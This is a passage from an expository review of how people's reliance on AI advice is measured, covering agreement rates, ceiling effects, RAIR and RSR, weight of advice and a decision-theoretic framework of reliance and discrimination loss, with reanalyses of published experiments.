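The full model can be hard to fit. *Word superiority and sentence superiority effects in post-cued letter-in-string identification*, a reading experiment with 40 items per condition, used a simpler set of random effects because that was the fullest version the software could estimate. The loan study's four cases are far too few to estimate how much cases vary, and a better model can't make up for having so few. Pias and colleagues' study of blurred photographs was in a stronger position because each participant rated 60 images and the analysis included random effects for both people and images.

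Sometimes the extra terms make no difference, but the only way to know is to fit a model that includes them. *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, an experiment on music by people and AI, first used a model with random effects for listeners only. It then added a random effect for the 18 pieces of music, but the estimated variance of that effect was zero and the results stayed the same.

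### Whether a ceiling hides or creates a difference

Agreement can't go above 100%, so an explanation has little room to raise it when people already agree most of the time. Doubling the odds of agreement raises a rate of 50% to 67%, but a rate of 95% only to 97.4%. An experiment with easy cases could therefore find almost no difference between a persuasive explanation and an unpersuasive one.

A ceiling can also create an interaction. In the invented table above, the explanation added 10 points in one category and 20 in the other. The odds rose from 4 to 9 in the first category and from 0.67 to 1.5 in the second. Both increased by a factor of 2.25, so the interaction disappears in the logistic model and β₃ is zero.

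The right scale depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how many decisions an explanation will change should use percentage points. Someone asking whether it is equally persuasive in both categories has some reason to prefer odds, which account for the limited room to rise near 100%. A paper that reports an interaction should state its scale. The choice matters less when the effects have opposite signs, as the gaps did in the income-prediction study, because converting points to odds can't turn a rise into a fall.

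Analysing percentages as if they had no upper limit can also give impossible results. *Mirror symmetry and aging*, a study of visual perception, gives the example of an average of 90% with a confidence interval from 65% to 115%. A logistic model avoids this, though it often leads to the same conclusions. *Fixation versus periphery in visual awareness* switched to logistic models after a reviewer pointed out that some of its data were close to the ceiling or floor, and the pattern of results hardly changed.

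In the loan study, the high-accuracy group with counterfactual explanations started at 3.59 agreements out of 4, so it could rise by at most 0.41. The low-accuracy group started at 3.16 and could rise by 0.84. This may partly explain why agreement rose only in the low-accuracy group. It can't explain why agreement fell in the high-accuracy group, but a group that starts unusually high by chance may well move back towards the average when people reconsider.

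### What the average says about individuals

Suppose 100 people judge ten cases each and agree with the model 70% of the time on average. Each person may have agreed on seven cases, or 70 people may have agreed on all ten and 30 on none. A better explanation might help the first group, while the second contains 70 people who may not be checking the model and 30 who ignore it. The standard deviation of participants' rates distinguishes the two possibilities, since it is zero in the first and about 46 points in the second. A later section describes an experiment on incorrect explanations in which the average hid two kinds of participant.

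Average agreement can change by the same amount in two groups while the spread changes differently. In the loan study, showing feature importance lowered average agreement about equally whether stated accuracy was high or low. But the standard deviation rose from 1.02 to 1.18 cases in the high-accuracy group and fell from 0.79 to 0.68 in the low-accuracy group. The explanations may have made agreement vary more between people in the first group and less in the second, though groups of 30 are too small to be confident about this.

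von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, plotted individual participants as well as averages. They asked 46 people to decide from lists of symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. In a two-step protocol, participants judged 60 patients with advice from a model trained on equal numbers of each disease (the balanced model) and 60 with a model trained mostly on dengue cases (the unbalanced model). The researchers chose the patients so that each model was right exactly half of the time.

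The first measure is how often people who were wrong switched to the AI's correct answer, and the second is how often people who were right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. With the balanced model, these rates were 55% and 58% on average. With the unbalanced model, they were 12% and 75%.

The averages for the balanced model obscure differences between participants. On average, people did each of these things a little more than half of the time, but only 20 of the 46 did both more often than the 33% that von Felten and colleagues treated as chance. Another 11 mostly followed the AI, and 7 mostly kept their own answers. The published counts leave out the remaining 8. With the unbalanced model, 39 of the 46 mostly kept their own answers, so the averages describe individuals fairly well.

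The same people used both models in random order, so differences between people can't explain the results. But the researchers drew each model's patients separately, and the two sets may have differed in difficulty. Participants had also read that dengue is very rare and that Europe had reported only six locally acquired cases. The unbalanced model often diagnosed dengue, and anyone who dismissed those diagnoses as unlikely would have scored low on switching and high on persistence even if they couldn't tell right advice from wrong. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the model's systematic errors and stopped relying on it. The averages are consistent with both explanations.

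One of their hypotheses was that the type of model would affect switching more than persistence. They counted it as confirmed because the effect sizes were 0.85 for switching and 0.40 for persistence, but they did not test the difference between the two. As with p-values, two effect sizes can look far apart even when the difference between them is uncertain. Every participant contributed to both measures, so the researchers could have tested the difference by comparing the two changes within each person.

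They did test an interaction for another claim, that people gradually became more inclined to diagnose dengue as they used the unbalanced model. The test supported the claim, but the analysis had no random effects for people or patients. It therefore treated about 11,000 diagnoses by 46 people as independent, which probably exaggerates the evidence. The published p-value of 0.003 is also too small, since the published z-score of 2.44 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.015.

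### When the average is what a deployer needs

An average is often enough for a practical decision. Suppose a bank is deciding whether to show explanations to all of its loan officers. Researchers randomly assign some officers to see them and draw the test cases at random from the bank's applications. The difference in average agreement then estimates how much the explanations would change agreement across the bank. If the difference is 5 percentage points, about 500 more decisions in every 10,000 would match the model.

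This estimate holds even if the explanations affect some officers or types of application more than others, because the bank has the same mix of officers and applications. The bank doesn't need to know the effect on each category unless it can show explanations for some applications and not others. It also doesn't need odds, because it wants to know how many decisions will change.

Averages are also easier to estimate than interactions. If two categories are equally common and the estimates of their effects are independent and equally precise, the estimated difference between the effects has twice the standard error of their average. A study would need about four times as many participants to estimate the difference as precisely as the average. A small study may therefore provide a usable average but almost no reliable information about how the effect varies.

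The bank can also avoid much of the problem of generalising over cases by giving each officer a different random set of applications. Westfall and colleagues note that the ordinary analysis is appropriate when no two participants see the same stimulus. An unusual application then affects only one officer's agreement rate, and a t-test on the officers' rates allows for variation in both people and cases.

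The estimate applies only to a mix of applications like the one in the experiment. Publishing the agreement rate and number of cases for each category would let others recalculate the average for their own mix.

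## Which reliance measures have been proposed instead, and what do they miss?

The measures proposed in place of the agreement rate take account of the participant's first answer, the right answer, or both.

An invented example shows how these measures differ. Suppose participants make 100 decisions in a two-step protocol, with two possible answers each time. In 60 decisions, the participant's first answer matches the model's and they keep it. The model is right in 50 of these and wrong in 10. In another 25, the model is right and the first answer is wrong, and participants switch to the model's answer in 20. In the last 15, the model is wrong and the first answer is right, and participants switch in 9. The agreement rate is (60 + 20 + 9) / 100, or 89%.

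### Eight patterns and three sets of labels

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, set out how three schools of research label them:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Technology dominance | Decisions in the example |
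|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | No label | Detrimental reliance | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 20 |
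| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | No label | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial reliance | 50 |

The traditional labels don't depend on the participant's first answer, so someone who was wrong before seeing the advice, and then received advice with the same mistake, counts as over-relying on the model. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) began the appropriateness school, which labels only the four patterns in which the first answer and the advice differ in correctness. The technology-dominance school, which follows a 2023 paper by Federico Cabitza and colleagues, labels all eight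 patterns. It also calls any switch to the model's answer "over-reliance", so a participant who corrects a mistake by switching shows "beneficial over-reliance". The other two schools would call that decision appropriate or correct.

### The formulas

The main measures for tasks with discrete answers are as follows:

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance rate | wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice | 19 ÷ 25 = 76% |
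| Under-reliance rate | right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 5 ÷ 75 = 6.7% |
| Switch fraction | switches to the model's answer ÷ first answers that differ from it | 29 ÷ 40 = 72.5% |
| Accuracy under initial disagreement | right final answers after a disagreement ÷ first answers that differ from the model's | 26 ÷ 40 = 65% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | switches to right advice ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and right advice | 20 ÷ 25 = 0.80 |
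| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | right first answers kept ÷ cases with a right first answer and wrong advice | 6 ÷ 15 = 0.40 |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | RAIR ÷ (1 − RSR) | 0.80 ÷ 0.60 = 1.33 |

Papers don't always use the same denominator for the over-reliance rate. The 76% in the table includes the 10 mistakes that participants and the model shared from the start. Without them, the rate is 9 out of 15, or 60%. In the appendix to their review, Raees and Papangelis divide harmful switches by all initial disagreements, which gives 9 out of 40, or 22.5%, for the same decisions.

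The switch fraction excludes cases where participants already agreed with the model, but it ignores whether the model's advice was right. If participants had switched in all 25 cases where the model was right and in only 4 where it was wrong, the switch fraction would still be 72.5%, but they would have ended up right in 36 of the 40 disagreements instead of 26.

Accuracy under initial disagreement does take the right answer into account. It is a weighted average of RAIR and RSR, so it depends on how often the model is right when the participant and the model disagree. Here the model is right in 25 of 40 disagreements, so someone who always switched to its answer would score 62.5%, only 2.5 percentage points below the participants' 65%.

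Schemmer and colleagues therefore report RAIR and RSR as two separate numbers. They reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for results that show complementary performance, where people and the model do better together than either does alone. The example barely meets this standard. Participants overruled the model correctly six times and incorrectly five times, so they made one more correct decision than the model, even though they accepted most of the wrong advice they could have resisted.

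*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) proposes the appropriate reliance ratio, which divides how often people switch to right advice by how often they switch to wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means that they switch equally often to both. The ratio doesn't measure how much advice people use. Someone who accepts 2% of right advice and 1% of wrong advice scores 2, and so does someone who accepts 100% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice. On the disagreements in the example, the first person would be right about 38% of the time and the second about 81%.

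#### Odds ratios for dominance

Cabitza and colleagues' measures use the same four patterns as RAIR and RSR. If N is the total number of decisions, then

automation bias = [harmful switches ÷ (N − harmful switches)] ÷ [right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ (N − right answers kept against wrong advice)]

detrimental algorithmic aversion = [right advice rejected after a wrong first answer ÷ (N − such rejections)] ÷ [helpful switches ÷ (N − helpful switches)]

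In the example, automation bias is (9 ÷ 91) ÷ (6 ÷ 94), or 1.55, and aversion is (5 ÷ 95) ÷ (20 ÷ 80), or 0.21. Casolin and colleagues explain that automation bias above 1 means the AI tends to pull people away from right answers, and aversion below 1 means people tend to let it correct their mistakes.

N includes decisions where the person and the model agreed from the start, so the results depend slightly on how many of these there are. Adding 900 such agreements would change the ratios to 1.50 and 0.25, even if participants handled every disagreement as before. The simple ratios 9 to 6 and 5 to 20 give almost the same information and are easier to interpret.

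#### Weight of advice for numerical answers

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. The usual measure is

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|

If someone guesses that a jar holds 600 beans, sees advice of 800 and changes the answer to 700, the weight is 0.5. (Raees and Papangelis's appendix inverts this formula, which would give 2.) The weight is 0.5 whether the jar holds 800 beans or 400, so it alone can't show whether following the advice was a good idea.

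The measure is also unstable when the first answer is close to the advice. One participant in Bo and colleagues' study guessed 600, received advice of 544 and then answered 4,480, which is a weight of −69.3 in the signed version of the formula. The researchers excluded weights above 5 or below −5 when they analyzed this measure.

### What researchers use

Raees and Papangelis counted the measures in the 22 experiments they reviewed:

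| Measure | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement rate | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |
| Accuracy under initial disagreement | 5 |
| Weight of advice | 1 |

The review concludes that agreement rates and switch fractions describe behaviour without showing whether the reliance was appropriate, and that researchers should separate measures of behaviour from measures of appropriate reliance. The table probably understates how common agreement rates are in the field, because the review left out experiments that reported only agreement, accuracy or switching.

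More of the experiments measured over-reliance than under-reliance. This can give a one-sided result, because an explanation that makes people stop relying on the model at all reduces over-reliance to zero.

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) also consider agreement and switching insufficient. They analysed four studies of medical diagnosis with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the AI's influence on decision quality varied widely between the studies and was greatest for X-rays. For MRI scans, clinicians' strong tendency to stick with their first answers limited how much the AI could help.

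### What the measures add in practice

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each participant saw 16 reviews and got wrong advice on eight. Half of the participants also saw which words had influenced the model. These explanations raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = 0.05), while RSR went from 71.9% to 69.5% (p = 0.54).

People without explanations switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time. They would have scored about the same if they had switched at random in 29% of disagreements. Their RSR of 71.9% is therefore weak evidence that they could recognise wrong advice, although the researchers took it as a sign that they could. A high RSR may only mean that people rarely change their minds, so it is hard to interpret without RAIR.

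Schemmer and colleagues also argue that explanations didn't simply make people switch more, since that would have significantly reduced RSR. This repeats the mistake from the previous section of comparing a significant result with a non-significant one. Switching rose by 9.3 points for right advice and 2.4 for wrong advice. Going by the published t values, the difference between these changes is only about 1.1 standard errors if the two are independent. (It would be more if people who switch often do so for both kinds of advice.)

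The accuracy figures support the argument better. Advice improved accuracy by 2.45 points in the group with explanations and reduced it by 1.56 points in the group without them (p = 0.02). However, 1.65 points of that 4.01-point gap exist because the group with explanations gave less accurate first answers.

Casolin and colleagues ran a two-part experiment with 274 participants. They found no evidence that explanations based on features, examples or both improved any form of reliance compared with advice alone. Explanations that included examples led people to rely more on wrong advice, although these explanations seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret. Researchers who measured only understanding might therefore have recommended them.

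A single score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people don't reject wrong advice more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that explanations raised an overall score by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, not a significant difference, and there was no sign that explanations affected the acceptance of right and wrong advice differently. The paper warns against reading the higher score as evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

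#### Three ways to make people more careful with a language model

Bo and colleagues randomly assigned 400 people to four versions of advice from GPT-4o and analysed the 397 who passed attention checks. The control group saw an answer and an explanation. A second group also saw a disclaimer telling them to verify the information. A third saw uncertain words highlighted in red, and a fourth got the reasoning without the final answer. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jelly beans were in two jars. They answered each question before and after seeing the advice.

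These are the results for the logic questions, with p-values for the comparison with the control group:

| | Control | Disclaimer | Highlighting | No final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.66 | 0.71 (p = 0.2) | 0.52 (p = 0.1) | 0.58 (p = 0.2) |
| RSR | 0.44 | 0.56 (p = 0.05) | 0.62 (p = 0.01) | 0.63 (p = 0.002) |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.17 | 1.62 (p = 0.04) | 1.35 (p = 0.2) | 1.54 (p = 0.09) |

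Highlighting and withholding the answer both made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but the estimates suggest they also made people less likely to accept correct advice. Bo and colleagues conclude that such interventions reduce over-reliance but generally don't improve appropriate reliance. An agreement rate would have shown only that people followed the model less often.

The disclaimer was the one exception, but the evidence for it is thin. Its ratio was 1.62, close to the 1.54 for advice without a final answer, but only the disclaimer's ratio was significantly above the control group's. Bo and colleagues compared ratios with the control group 12 times across both tasks, and only this comparison was significant. There were also only two logic questions, so it is unclear whether the effect would hold for others.

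Overall, advice raised accuracy on the logic questions from 36.0% to 46.1%. If participants had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's, they would have reached 62.1%. Their confidence rose more when they chose wrongly than when they chose correctly (p = 0.02).

Bo and colleagues also define RSR differently from Schemmer and colleagues. They count keeping a wrong answer as correct self-reliance if the model's answer was a different wrong one, which could happen because the logic questions had five options. An RSR of 0.63 therefore doesn't mean that people kept 63% of their right answers.

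For the jars, the researchers had to decide how far someone must move towards the advice before it counts as reliance. The control group's results depended heavily on this choice:

| Movement that counts as reliance | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| Almost any (weight above 0.01) | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| More than halfway (above 0.5) | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Nearly all the way (above 0.99) | 0.47 | 0.68 |

The same people seem to accept almost everything by the first threshold and to be fairly cautious by the last. No intervention significantly improved the ratio at any of the three thresholds. With advice, the average error rose from 45.7% to 47.0%, so people moved towards the model's estimates without getting closer to the truth.

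### The price of a first answer

All of these measures except the over-reliance and under-reliance rates require people to answer before they see the AI's advice, and this can change what people do, as the study of veterinary radiologists suggested. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that answering first is a form of "cognitive forcing", a technique for making people think before they accept advice. Their control group may therefore have been more careful than ordinary chatbot users, which would leave less room for the interventions to help.

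They give two reasons for using the design anyway. It resembles a student trying a problem before checking with ChatGPT, and paid participants who see the advice immediately have little reason to engage with the task, so their over-reliance may be artificially high. Whether asking for a first answer makes an experiment more or less realistic depends on how people will use the system.

Payment can also distort the second answer. Bo and colleagues paid a bonus for a right answer at either stage, and they note that participants may have hedged by giving a different answer each time. Someone who hedged would appear to rely on the model even if they didn't believe it. Paying for only one of the two answers, chosen at random, would remove the incentive to hedge.

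Researchers who don't want to ask for a first answer can still report over-reliance and under-reliance rates, and use the control-group method described earlier to estimate average overlap.

### The decisions that drop out

RAIR, RSR and the switch fraction exclude cases where the person and the model agreed from the start. Schemmer and colleagues argue that if the person keeps the shared answer, there is no objective way to tell whether they relied on the model or themselves. The researchers also doubt that abandoning a shared answer has anything to do with reliance.

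But some of the excluded cases matter for judging an explanation. In the example, participants and the model made the same mistake 10 times. Suppose a better explanation exposed the model's faulty reasoning and led participants to correct 5 of these mistakes. Accuracy would rise by 5 points, but RAIR, RSR and the switch fraction would stay the same. The traditional over-reliance rate would fall from 76% to 56%, so reporting it alongside the other three measures is useful.

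Likewise, if the physicians in the sepsis study had given first answers, these measures would have missed some who started with a poor plan, received a different poor plan and used it to find a good one. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues more broadly that measures of reliance and task performance overlook other kinds of value AI can give clinicians.

The share of answers that drops out depends on the task. Bo and colleagues kept 87.1% of the answers to the logic questions, but only about a third of the decisions in Berger and colleagues' datasets would remain. For the jar estimates, exact agreement was very unlikely, so Bo and colleagues counted estimates within about 10% of the advice as agreement, with a wider margin for small numbers. A 5% margin gave similar results.

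Excluding agreements also makes different kinds of people harder to compare. An expert may disagree with correct advice only on very difficult cases, while a novice also disagrees on easy ones. The expert could have a lower RAIR despite being better at judging advice. Random assignment largely avoids this problem when the groups differ only in the explanations they see after answering. The problem may return later in the experiment if people learn from the explanations and start giving better first answers.

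### Ratios from a handful of cases

In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, participants were right on their own a little over half of the time. Each participant received eight pieces of right advice and eight of wrong advice, so a typical participant's RAIR and RSR were each based on about four decisions. Changing one of those decisions would move the ratio by about 25 percentage points.

Pooling decisions across participants helps, but the counts can still be small. In the example, RSR is 6 out of 15, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.16 to 0.68. For the appropriate reliance ratio of 1.33, the interval is about 0.84 to 2.1, so the data are consistent with people switching as readily to wrong advice as to right advice. Both intervals are calculated as if the decisions were independent, and would probably be wider if several decisions came from the same person.

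*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. It counts a case as automation bias when someone switches from their own answer to wrong advice. This happened 143 times in one sample (9.0%) and 20 times in the other (3.9%). Twenty cases are enough for a rough overall rate, but dividing them by type of explanation would leave very few in each group.

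Accurate models make the problem worse. If a model is right 90% of the time, only about 10 of every 100 decisions involve wrong advice, and people will have made the same mistake in some of those. Schemmer and colleagues' model was 86% accurate, so they chose reviews on which half of its advice was wrong. This makes the ratios more precise, but they measure reliance on an unusually unreliable advisor, and people might rely differently on a more accurate one.

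### When no answer is simply right

Except for the switch fraction and weight of advice, these measures require the researcher to know which answers are right. Ibrahim and colleagues explain why this requirement often isn't met with language models. A reply can be partly correct, or it can concern a question with no settled answer, such as whether to change careers. It may give arguments for two options and recommend neither. If a user accepts the model's argument but rejects its recommendation, it isn't clear whether they relied on it. In a long conversation, the model may also influence how someone thinks about a problem before they have formed their own answer.

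Bo and colleagues addressed some of this in their study of the jars. A model's estimate can be wrong and still be closer to the truth than the participant's, so they counted a move towards it as correct reliance if it reduced the participant's error. This works for any task where one answer is measurably better than another. They suggest that it could extend to code, judged by whether it runs, and to travel plans, judged by whether they meet their requirements.

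For writing and other open-ended work, Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of the model's output people adopt. One option is edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. A researcher could also compare a user's draft with the final version, or measure how similar the two are in meaning, sentence by sentence. But like the agreement rate, these methods don't show whether the suggestions people adopted were good.

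Another proposal is to record whether people check what they are told, for example by clicking on sources or asking follow-up questions. If people rely heavily on a model and rarely check it, they may be over-relying even if its answers happen to be right. This measure requires no answer key, but an expert may have good reason not to check something she already knows. Researchers can also plant errors in the output so that they know the correct answer for at least part of a text.

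The most ambitious proposal is to judge reliance by its results, such as whether users achieved their goals or their well-being suffered, if necessary weeks later. Over-reliance would mean relying on the model and not getting the desired outcome. Under-reliance would mean not relying on it and missing a desired outcome that was possible only with its help. To identify under-reliance, researchers would need to know what would have happened if the user had relied on the model. Nobody can observe that for a single user, so they would have to compare randomly assigned groups. Judging by results also counts sensible choices as over- or under-reliance when they turn out badly, which leads to the decision-theoretic account in the next section.

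## Can the amount of reliance be separated from the skill of knowing when to rely?

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on short hotel reviews, and a person who can't judge these reviews always accepts its advice. One decision in five will be wrong. Under the measures in the previous section, each of these mistakes counts as over-reliance, even though the person had no way to spot them and would do worse by following the model less.

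*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, a 2024 paper by Ziyang Guo, Yifan Wu, Jason Hartline and Jessica Hullman, compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. This lets researchers ask separately how often people follow a model and whether they follow it in the right cases.

### The objection to judging by outcomes

Researchers usually call reliance appropriate when people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Hullman criticised this definition in a blog post, *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023), but it is still common, and von Felten and colleagues used it in 2025.

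Guo, Wu and colleagues argue that the definition mixes up two problems. Some people misjudge how often the model is right overall, and telling them its accuracy might help. Others know its accuracy but can't tell which cases it will get wrong, and they may need better explanations or a stronger incentive to think about each case.

The usual definition can also make over-reliance look like the bigger problem when people should rely on the model more. Suppose a person and a model disagree on 100 cases with two possible answers, and the model is right in 80 of them. If the person follows it in a random 60% of cases, she accepts 12 of its 20 wrong answers and rejects 32 of its 80 right ones. Her over-reliance rate is 60% and her under-reliance rate is 40%, but she gets only 56 cases right and would get 80 right by always following the model. Guo, Wu and colleagues see the same contradiction in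 published studies where people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. These results suggest that people should have followed the AI more, but the researchers blamed most of the lost accuracy on people accepting wrong advice.

### An ideal decision-maker and two kinds of loss

In this invented example, a reader and a model disagree about 100 hotel reviews, each of which is either genuine or fake. The model is right about 80% of the 60 short reviews and 30% of the 40 long ones. The framework defines these quantities:

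| Quantity | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | Share of disagreements in which the final answer is the model's | Depends on the reader |
| Rational baseline (R₀) | Score from always following the model or never following it, whichever is better | 60 |
| Rational benchmark (R) | Best expected score for someone who sees the case and both answers, and knows how often each is right on such cases | 76 |
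| Best score at a given reliance level (Rᵐ) | Best expected score for someone who follows the model exactly that often | 76 at 60%, 64 at 90% |
| Actual score (B) | What the reader achieves | Depends on the reader |

Always following the model gives 48 right answers on short reviews and 12 on long ones, a total of 60. Never following it gives 40, so the baseline, which is the higher of the two totals, is 60. The ideal decision-maker follows the model on short reviews and keeps her own answers on long ones, which gives 48 + 28 = 76.

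Her reliance level is therefore 60%, and this is the appropriate level for the task. Over-reliance here means following the model more often than she would, and under-reliance means following it less often. Both terms describe a pattern over many decisions, so a single mistake can't be over-reliance. The ideal decision-maker herself accepts wrong advice 12 times and rejects right advice 12 times. (By the measures in the previous section, her RAIR would be 0.80 and her RSR 0.70.)

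The framework then splits the gap between the benchmark and a person's actual score into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the model too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases. Dividing each loss by R − R₀, which is 16 here, gives it as a share of what an ideal decision-maker could gain by choosing case by case.

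Someone who follows the model in 60% of cases, chosen at random, gets 52 right. Since 60% is the ideal level of reliance, she has no reliance loss, but her discrimination loss is (76 − 52) ÷ 16, or 1.5. Someone else follows the model in 90% of cases, chosen as well as possible, and keeps her own answer only on 10 long reviews. She gets 64 right, with no discrimination loss and a reliance loss of (76 − 64) ÷ 16, or 0.75.

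Most people would have some reliance loss and some discrimination loss. A reader who follows the model on 50 short reviews and 25 long ones gets 60 right, the same score as always following it. The best score at a reliance level of 75% is 70, so the reliance loss is 0.375 and the discrimination loss is 0.625.

Following the model too rarely can lose a different number of right answers than following it too often. In this example, with the best choice of cases, following the model in 10 too few cases loses 6 right answers, and following it in 10 too many loses 4. If the person and the model were equally likely to be right in every case, any level of reliance would give the same score and there would be no reliance loss.

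### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo, Wu and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. They plotted the losses without giving the values, so the results below are mostly about which loss was larger.

Lai and Tan (2018, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*) asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. They concluded that people made better decisions, and accepted more of the model's predictions, when the model gave them more information. Among the groups that saw predictions, performance and acceptance were lowest when people saw only the prediction and highest when they also saw a statement of the model's accuracy. Groups that saw the prediction with similar reviews, or with a heatmap of influential words, came in between.

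In the reanalysis, all of these groups would have scored higher by following the model every time. They followed it so rarely that even if they had chosen perfectly when to do so, they would have scored below the model alone. The benchmark was also only slightly above the baseline. According to Berger and colleagues, the model was 87% accurate and unaided people were 51% accurate. If their errors were unrelated, the model would be wrong and the person right in only about 7% of cases, so people could add little. Guo, Wu and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together than either alone.

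They also found that reliance loss was similar for heatmaps and the accuracy statement, but that discrimination loss was smaller with the accuracy statement. They suggest that knowing the model's accuracy helped people tell good advice from bad. This could happen if, for example, people disagreed with the model only on the reviews they felt surest about. But the statement was the same for every review, and discrimination loss tends to fall when people follow a model more often, even if they choose the cases at random. In the example above, someone who follows the model at random has a discrimination loss of 1.5 at a reliance level of 60%, 0.375 at 90% and zero at 100%. People who read the accuracy statement accepted the most predictions, which may explain some of the difference.

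The second reanalysis changed the diagnosis made in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues. One experiment in that paper used 20 questions from an LSAT preparation book. The AI got 65% of them right, close to the 67% people scored in a pilot. About 100 people in each group saw the AI's answer and confidence, either alone or with one of three styles of explanation. Every group did better than the AI or unaided people, but explanations gave no significant improvement over confidence alone. Explaining the AI's top answer helped when that answer was right and hurt when it was wrong, so the researchers suspected over-reliance.

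Guo, Wu and colleagues agree that participants followed the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so making people more sceptical in general would not have helped much. The reanalysis suggests that participants needed explanations that show where the AI is likely to fail. The original paper was right that people and AI did better together, but participants achieved only a small part of the possible improvement over the AI's own score.

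The third reanalysis used data from *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021). Participants read profiles of defendants and predicted whether each would be re-arrested, giving both a yes-or-no answer and a probability. One group saw the AI's prediction from the start, and the other answered alone first and could then revise. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups.

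The reanalysis did find a difference, because the baseline was slightly higher for the group that saw the prediction immediately. People who answered alone first did better relative to the baseline and benchmark. Their reliance loss was lower, though their discrimination loss was slightly higher. Answering first may therefore help people follow the AI about as often as they should without helping them choose when to follow it. The evidence for this is shaky, because according to a sentence in the paper's appendix, the other group had the lower reliance loss.

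### What an explanation can change

Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that an explanation gives an ideal decision-maker no new information, so a better explanation can't raise the benchmark. It can only bring people closer to the benchmark. If the explanation drew attention to a review's length, for example, the reader who followed the model at random might learn to separate short reviews from long ones. Her score could then rise from 52 to at most 76.

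An explanation can raise people's accuracy for reasons unrelated to its content. Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed the hotel-review data and found that heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), but heatmaps that highlighted random words also raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Random highlighting can't help anyone tell right predictions from wrong ones, so most of this gain probably came from people following a very accurate model more often.

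They also propose a check to run before an experiment. Researchers first collect people's decisions without explanations, then estimate how much an ideal agent who saw those decisions would gain from also seeing the explanations. For the book and beer reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study, the estimated gain from most explanations was almost zero. The experiment confirmed this, with effects on accuracy between −2 and +1 points. A pilot could have shown the researchers that these explanations were unlikely to help.

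Related work measures how much useful information people's decisions contain. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), AI predictions captured about 65% of the available information value in one task, and people's unaided decisions captured about 15%. Decisions made with the AI's help captured only about 30%, so people left much of the AI's information unused. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests designing explanations to point to information that the AI uses and people don't. *ComplLLM* (2026) builds on this idea by training language models to explain useful information that decision-makers have missed.

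These estimates all describe what an ideal decision-maker could do with the information. Real people may not be able to use it, even with a very good explanation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that people may misinterpret an AI's recommendation or give it too much or too little weight.

### What the method needs

The framework depends on what each person would have answered alone. In the hotel-review and LSAT experiments, people who received advice gave only one answer, so Guo, Wu and colleagues modelled each participant's unaided answer as a random draw from the answers that people gave to the same case. This may be adequate for group averages, but it can't show whether a particular participant followed the model or already agreed with it.

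It also assumes that the final answer is either the person's or the model's. On an LSAT question with four options, someone whose own answer and the AI's are both wrong could use the AI's answer to find a third one that is right, and so beat the supposed upper limit. The authors acknowledge a similar problem with numerical answers. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that treating reliance as acceptance or rejection comes from studies of models that predict a single label, so it fits chatbots less well.

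#### A score for each decision

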